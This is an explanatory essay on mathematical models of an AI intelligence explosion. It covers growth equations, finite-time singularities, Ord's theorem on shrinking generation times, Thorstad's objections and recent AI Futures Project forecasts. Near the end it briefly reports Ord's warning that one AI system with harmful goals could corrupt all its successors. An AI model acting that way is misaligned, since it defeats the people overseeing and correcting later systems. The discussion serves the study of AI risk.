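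Yudkowsky (2001) begins *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (first written in 1996) by asking what happens to the two-year doubling of computing speed when AIs do the research. His argument assumes that each doubling takes two years of the researchers' work, not two calendar years, and that the researchers run on the improving chips. In the later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guessed that much faster computers would hardly help human chip engineers, perhaps shortening a doubling from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing speed isn't what limits their research.

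Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a more detailed version. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He wrote c for the size of the whole research community, counting the human part as 1. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on AI researchers. His equations are

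dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

According to the first, spending adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. The constant 0.173 gives a halving time of four years when c is 1. Together the equations give

dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time. If R is 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting prices buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, this takes about 11 years. If R is 0.01, it takes a little over 21 years.

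Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million in 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from 2025 on, c would become infinite around 2036. He did not take this literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

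Even that forecast depends on the equations holding almost until the infinite point. With R at 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double, and it reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before that point.

### The general equation

Many of these models use some version of the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A measures AI capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k and r are constants. The exponent r determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement.

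When r is 1, the solution is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. Every doubling takes the same time, and A is finite at every date.

When r is 2, 1/A is easier to follow than A. If A rises by a small amount, 1/A falls by that amount divided by A². Since A rises at a rate of kA², 1/A falls at the constant rate k. It starts at 1/A₀ and reaches zero after time 1/(kA₀), when A becomes infinite. If k and A₀ are both 1, then A = 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8, so its doublings follow the same timetable as the steps of an accelerated Turing machine.

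For other values of r, each doubling of A requires twice as large an increase as the one before, but A increases 2ʳ times as fast throughout. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2ʳ, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the previous one. If r is even slightly above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until A is infinite, if the first doubling takes a year |
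|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.01 | 0.993 times as long | 145 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years |
| 3 | A quarter as long | 1.3 years |

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that setting r to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and, with k and A₀ equal to 1, finds the solution (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which becomes infinite at t = n. As the exponent approaches 1, n grows and the singularity moves later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

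A growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can look like ordinary exponential growth for a long time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. People add knowledge at a steady rate, and computers add more in proportion to their speed. If people alone would double computing speed every two years, then ten years before the singularity the computers' contribution makes speed only 3% higher. Four years before, it makes speed a third higher, and one month before, 35 times as high. Past data might therefore fit both a curve that reaches infinity and one that never does.

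Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions. There is still a singularity if speed grows as the square of knowledge, but progress is only exponential if speed grows in proportion to knowledge.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the table, all growth faster than exponential becomes infinite, but this is only because the equation uses a power of A. Ord allows the rate of increase to be any positive function of A, written f(A). Rising by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from A₀ to infinity is

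t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth has a finite-time singularity exactly when this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If f(A) fell to zero at some point, growth would stop there.

If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date. If f(A) = A(log A)², the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n². These times have a finite sum, so there is a singularity.

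When f(A) is A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A itself grows doubly exponentially. For example, if A starts at 10 and its number of zeros doubles every year, A reaches 10,000 after two years and a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros after ten.

Moravec found the same boundary by experimenting with equations. Multiplying by a further factor of log log A makes growth faster still without producing a singularity, and so does then multiplying by log log log A, and so on. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

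The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the A log A form, even though his name is closely linked with the technological singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he reports "double" exponential growth in the history of technology. Ord notes that Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to explain in a finite world. The A log A form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work.

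In continuous growth equations, only a narrow range of functions produces growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite at a finite date. That range is much wider if improvements arrive in separate rounds that each take time.

Rising growth rates are not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would eventually outpace every exponential but still be finite at every date. Whether A becomes infinite at a finite date depends on f(A) for arbitrarily large A, so Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity unless we also assume a form for the equation.

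### Research that gets harder as it advances

Solomonoff assumed that the same number of researchers could keep halving the cost of computing at the same pace forever. Economists usually expect research to get harder. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The positive number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A has an exponent below 1, so if L stays constant, each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

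The result changes if AI does the research. Let A measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power available. The supply of AI labour is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the general equation with r = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra AI labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of research. In these terms, Solomonoff's model has λ = 1 and β = 0, so r = 2.

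Suppose instead that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling takes about 32% longer than the one before. With AI researchers, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13% less time.

In this model, an increase in A means that the same computers provide more AI labour, but individual AIs don't necessarily become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He suggests that the model may understate what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

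However, Tadepalli objects that the model treats enough weak researchers as equal to any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so requires AI to become more capable as well as more efficient.

### Estimates of the returns to research

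Researchers who estimate these returns often report the ratio λ/β and also call it r. This ratio differs from the exponent 1 + λ − β, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

The ratio, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once, is easier to measure. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) by comparing how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of human researchers was growing. They concluded that software was probably improving faster, so in their model progress accelerates once AI does all the research, even on a fixed stock of chips.

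Davidson and other colleagues published a broader model in 2026. As Tadepalli describes it, AI is one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop, and the outcome depends partly on how quickly automation spreads.

Tadepalli's own estimates, from October 2026, separate two kinds of return. The return on efficiency corresponds to the ratio above. The return on capability measures how quickly AI removes the bottleneck left by tasks that only people can do. Both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and people.

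| Return | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its range of plausible values, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency improvement, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

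A return just above 1 would also produce a slow explosion at first. If efficiency were the limiting factor and its return were 1.07, each doubling of total research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. A still becomes infinite at a finite date in this model, but the date could be so distant that some real limit would take effect long before then.

### What would actually become infinite

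Modellers don't expect their equations to hold all the way to the infinite point, because no real research programme could progress as fast as the equations require near it. For example, if r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, A reaches a million times its starting value about one minute before it becomes infinite.

Ord compares such equations with exponential models of a growing population, which work well until the population nears the limit of its resources. A standard way to represent a limit of K is

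dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is a thousandth of K, the second term reduces growth by only 0.1%. When A reaches K, growth stops. Similar corrections work for faster kinds of growth. For AI, silicon chips, neural networks or a lack of training data might impose a limit well below the highest intelligence that physics allows. A model in which AI progress becomes infinite could still be useful if it describes a large rise in capability before the limit takes effect.

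Some measures of progress can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the number of tasks a system completes per failure. If it fails once in every 100 tasks, the number is about 100, and if it fails once in a million, the number is about a million. If it never fails, the number is infinite, even if the system only does simple work.

A popular measure of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord thinks a model that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite score but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

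This affects real forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the METR trend should eventually go to infinity, because some AI systems will outperform people on tasks of every length. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has a serious weakness because nobody knows which score, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding. They now prefer to base forecasts on how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

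### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

A forecast may also fail because growth stops accelerating long before intelligence reaches any limit. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the assumption that growth will keep accelerating until AI is far beyond it. He criticises a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs exceptionally strong evidence.

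His main historical example is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued growth would make the population infinite in 2026. The date they chose, 13 November, passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen.

The example also shows why people take such models seriously. Ord cites Michael Kremer's finding that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the past million years, which corresponds to r = 2. When Felten claimed in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but asked whether the economy might reach growth of 10%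 or 100% a year first. The history of population supports both men, because it shows that growth can accelerate for a very long time and then stop accelerating while the total is still far from infinite.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, so the industry needed far more people and money to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

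But the semiconductor figures do not support his conclusion as clearly as he suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Keeping up that pace took an 18-fold increase in research effort, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. If effort had grown in proportion to chip performance, as Solomonoff imagined for AI researchers, it would have grown far more than 18-fold, and the doublings would have become shorter. The calculation leaves out the cost of factories and the physical limits of silicon. Thorstad also raises these, and they may stop chips from improving however many researchers there are.

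Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion by themselves, and the models already include them as β. Thorstad's objection works better against the assumption that returns stay constant as AI improves. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small increase in the ability to design machines can produce a much larger increase in what those machines can do, citing the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Tadepalli's estimates draw on much more data, but they too assume constant returns at every level of technology, including levels nobody has observed.

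### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Forecasters can expect very rapid change without assuming that growth keeps accelerating. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI does grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow much faster than it does today, even if AI's growth rate never rises.

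The AI Futures Project includes feedback in its main model, which has three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires "research taste", the project's term for skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Finally, AI takes over all AI research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, so the model never produces infinite intelligence. Each doubling of capability can take less time than the last if research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months this way, while in others the acceleration dies out and further progress needs more computing power.

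On 10 November 2026 the project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless AI companies deliberately slow down. This is a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

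Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The table shows some of the methods they used to turn current trends into a date.

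| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Does it include further acceleration from AI doing research? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the exponential rise in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
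| Keep only the runs of the main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 | Yes |

The three methods without further acceleration all give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on an equation that goes to infinity. Feedback brings the date forward by some months and matters more for what happens after a superhuman researcher arrives. However, all four methods rely on recent trends that may not last. Lifland and colleagues warn that productivity gains reported by staff may be too high, and the main model gives later dates when they also require it to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

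The group's forecasts have changed a great deal in a year. In December 2025 its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because of changes in the model rather than new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group now expects a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, before that date. In August even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the model's errors but have not reached a firm conclusion.

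## Why the length of each improvement cycle decides whether growth can become infinite

Most of the growth equations above contain no delays. In them, research speeds up as soon as AI improves, and the faster research immediately improves AI again. In practice, developers have to turn an idea into a working system before that system can help with the next idea. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His main result is that AI progress can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough.

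### Growth that arrives in rounds

Ord compares the improvement process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Such short steps are hard to hear, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. A round of AI research can last months or years, so a model of it needs to account for the length of each step.

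Let Aₙ be the capability of AI after n rounds, and let f(Aₙ) be the gain in the next round. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose A starts at 2, and each round takes a year and adds f(A) = A². The continuous equation dA/dt = A² would make A infinite after six months. In yearly rounds, A instead goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and reaches about 10.7 trillion after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after any number of years, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount. A stays finite even if f(A) = e^A, which makes it grow as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller each year.

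Growth over any finite period stays finite even if rounds get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length. If every round lasts at least a minute, at most 525,600 fit into a year, and that many finite gains add up to a finite total.

### The theorem and its proof

Ord then lets the rounds vary in length and writes Tₙ for the generation time of round n. He proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

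- **The Zeno condition:** the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- **The boundlessness condition:** Aₙ grows past every finite level as n increases.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the generation times have an infinite sum. Then only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is finite at that date.
2. Suppose Aₙ never rises above some finite level. Then A stays below that level however many rounds take place. Both conditions are therefore necessary.
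3. Suppose both conditions hold, and call the sum of the generation times t∞. Pick any level, however high. Some round takes A past it, and that round ends before t∞ because later rounds still have to fit in. A therefore passes every finite level before t∞.

Very large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. But if the Zeno condition holds, adding 1 to A in every round is enough for infinite growth. Even adding 1/n in round n is enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Generation times of 1/n are too long because their sum also grows without limit.

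Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. The table assumes that the first round takes a year and that A starts at 1.

| | Enormous gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round n | 1/n years | 1/n^1.01 years |
| What round n does to A | Multiplies it by 2^A | Adds 1/n |
| Time that infinitely many rounds take | Infinite | About 100.6 years |
| Does A become infinite at a finite date? | No | Yes |

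With enormous gains, A goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits. After 100.6 years, about 3 × 10⁴³ rounds have taken place and A is still finite. With tiny gains, A eventually becomes infinite, but one year before that it has risen by only about 461. When the total rise reaches 1,000, less than two days remain. For the first hundred years, the process with enormous gains would be far more dramatic to live through, even though it has no singularity.

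The doubling time, a more familiar measure, can be misleading here because it combines the length of a round with the size of the gain. Suppose each round takes a year, and A grows 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, then three months, then six weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. But the second round contains two doublings, the third contains four, and so on, so each round still takes a full year and A never becomes infinite. Doubling times that shrink towards zero mean that growth is faster than exponential, but we need the generation times to find out whether it can become infinite.

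### The likeness to an accelerated Turing machine

If each round takes half as long as the last, the rounds follow the same timetable as the steps of an accelerated Turing machine, which Ord described in 2002. The Zeno condition also covers smaller reductions. If each round were only 1% shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds would take 100 times as long as the first. An accelerated machine could also use that timetable.

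An accelerated Turing machine follows one fixed rule table, and we stipulate that its steps get shorter. But in an intelligence explosion the program changes from round to round, and those changes have to make the rounds shorter. Even if every system were twice as fast as the last, the rounds would all last equally long if each successor also took twice as much work to design.

The accelerated machine can settle a halting question without improving at anything, by repeating the same simple operations and changing its output square at most once. A singularity in AI capability also requires some measure of capability to grow without limit.

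Changing the program does not by itself let a system compute anything new. An ordinary Turing machine can keep the current program on its tape, run it and replace it with the next one, so if no information arrives from outside, a single fixed rule table can carry out the whole series of improvements. At any time before t∞, the improving system has completed only finitely many rounds, so it has not gained the accelerated machine's ability to decide halting. The rounds also do not determine the system's state at t∞, just as the accelerated machine's steps do not determine what its output square shows at one second. This matters less to a forecaster, who expects the process to slow down long before then.

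### How short a round can become

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Different ways of improving AI take very different amounts of time.

| What people or AI systems improve | Approximate length of a round |
|---|---|
| The technology for making chips, for example a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints their finest features | Decades |
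| The main training process of a model | Months |
| The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools | Seconds |

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months and the gap between major releases at one to two years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes that chip production has the longest delays because it requires new factories.

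The shortest improvement cycles also change the AI system the least. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffold every few seconds, but Ord expects it to run out of useful changes quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Lasting improvement would also require slower work, such as training a new model. AI might greatly shorten this work, but halving a three-month training run 23 times would already cut it to about a second, and another 144 halvings would bring it below the Planck time.

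Rounds might even get longer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking new systems may take more resources. If developers need a month to test whether a new system is better and safe to use, each round takes at least a month, however fast the design work becomes.

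### What growth looks like when rounds stop getting shorter

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. If each one still multiplies A by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first.
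4. A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

To see the effect of a minimum length, suppose A starts at 1 and doubles every round. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before.

| Rounds completed | A | Months elapsed with no minimum | Months elapsed if no round can take less than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 78 |
| 24 | 17 million | 110 | 110 |
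| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 119.4 | 136 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 119.997 | 186 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 120 | Never |

The two cases are identical for the first nine years. After that, A reaches infinity within ten months in one case, while in the other it keeps doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year. If each round in that second case added a fixed amount to A instead of doubling it, growth would eventually become linear.

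A shortage of resources could also limit growth in the last phase. Ord points out that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so even a perfectly designed system might have to wait a very long time for the resources it needs to become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to flatten this type of growth into an S-shaped curve long before a singularity, but they say nobody knows when those obstacles will take effect in AI research.

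### Shorter training runs and overlapping rounds

The growth models that economists use can still produce singularities. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. A minimum delay in every loop would remove this singularity, though growth might still be very fast.

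Forethought accepts that training takes time but argues that this need not stop progress from accelerating. It roughly estimates that AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Training adds a sixth doubling, which developers would use to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, and so in half the time. Every six doublings would then halve the length of the whole cycle. If this continued forever, generation times would satisfy the Zeno condition, so the argument is consistent with Ord's theorem, and the disagreement is about how far training times can fall.

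The delay from retraining would matter more if growth started suddenly. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, AI capability becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining, about 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and about 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Shortening training runs before AI takes over the research could therefore leave people less time to respond.

Training time limits how many rounds of improvement can build on one another, even if the rounds overlap. Developers go on improving software while the next model trains, and they could start a new training run every week. But if each run takes three months, an idea has to wait three months before a model that uses it can help produce further ideas. At most four such waits can follow one another in a year, although overlapping runs can increase the gain from each.

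Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a result of this kind for progress that is continuous, with no separate rounds. They modify Jones's equation so that the amount of AI labour at time t depends on capability at an earlier time, t − D:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

Here c and k are constants, and λ and β have the same roles as before. The proof has three steps:

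1. Replace A with B = A^β. The factor A(t)^(1−β) cancels, which leaves dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^(λ/β), where C is another constant.
2. For the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start. These are finite, so B rises by a finite amount.
3. The values from that period determine the growth in the next one, and so on. Every date falls within some such period, so B is finite at every date, and so is A.

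In Li and colleagues' illustration, A would become infinite after about 17 months if there were no delay. With a three-month delay, A stays finite, but its number of digits eventually doubles about every six months.

The proof does not cover systems with some immediate feedback. All real feedback takes time, since even changing a scaffold takes a few seconds. But if a loop of a few seconds could keep producing large improvements by itself, people would have no useful time to react, even though the delay would rule out infinite growth. The practical importance of generation times therefore depends on the shortest loop that can sustain progress. Ord argues that very short loops soon run out of improvements, but this is a judgement about AI research, not part of his theorem.

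### Measures that become infinite when ability does not

The Zeno condition involves only times, so it does not depend on how we measure capability. The boundlessness condition does depend on the measure, but many measures give the same result, because if A grows without limit, so does log A. Ord notes that the distinction between exponential and faster growth is less robust to a change of measure. If A grows doubly exponentially, log A grows only exponentially.

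Problems arise when one measure can become infinite while another has a maximum, as with a system's tasks per failure and its success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. If the success rate rises steadily from 90% to 100% over a year, the number of tasks per failure is about 10 at the start, 20 after six months, 100 when a tenth of the year is left and infinite at the end. The growth equation gives the same curve when r is 2, even though the success rate has risen in a straight line.

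Physicists call such an infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measurement. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, a quantity becomes infinite at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing infinite happens there. Changing coordinates removes this infinity, but not the one at the centre.

METR's time horizon could become infinite in the same way. The test's tasks take a skilled person at most 16 hours, and METR warns that the current version cannot measure longer horizons. Even with longer tasks, an infinite score would not mean the system worked faster, so Ord doubts that progress on this measure would make generation times shrink rapidly.

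Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure of intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, in which case even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that is better than people at everything.

### What a limited record can show

Suppose a company's last four rounds of improvement took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the halving continues forever, infinitely many rounds fit into the two years after the first one began. If rounds level off at one month, A never becomes infinite. The four rounds so far fit both possibilities equally well. Ord therefore recommends looking at other evidence too, such as how much further generation times could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times,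 especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

Even detecting acceleration can take a long time. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every new idea as it arrives and must decide whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating in one specified way. The observer knows the initial rate at which ideas arrive and how quickly that rate would rise if growth were accelerating. The table shows how long the observer needs to limit the chance of error to 5%, using the same illustrative values as before.

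| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

A real observer would know much less than the ideal observer. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect it reliably, because very weak acceleration looks almost the same as steady growth. Even the ideal observer can predict a singularity only because the test excludes every other possibility, including a minimum generation time.

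### The dangers of a merely tenfold speed-up

In a July 2026 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI systems improving their successors would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible and thinks even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous. In the paper, Ord gives the example of research running ten times faster than people could manage alone. If capability would otherwise follow the curve A(t), it now follows A(10t), so each year brings a decade of progress. The curve keeps its basic shape and has a singularity only if the original curve had one.

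At that pace, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of AI progress. A company six months behind the leader would trail by five years' worth of progress at the old pace, which could let the leader dominate its rivals. Ord also warns that safety research might not speed up as much as work on new abilities, and that a single AI system with harmful goals could corrupt all its successors.

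*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a speed-up of the same size across all of technology. It argues that governments would then have to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions one after another, for example about new weapons of mass destruction or the use of AI to support autocracies.

A minimum generation time might not prevent very rapid progress. If each round of improvement took at least three months, four rounds could still produce a decade of progress in a year, provided each achieved as much as two and a half years of research does now. Ord points out that larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause before much stronger ones arrive.
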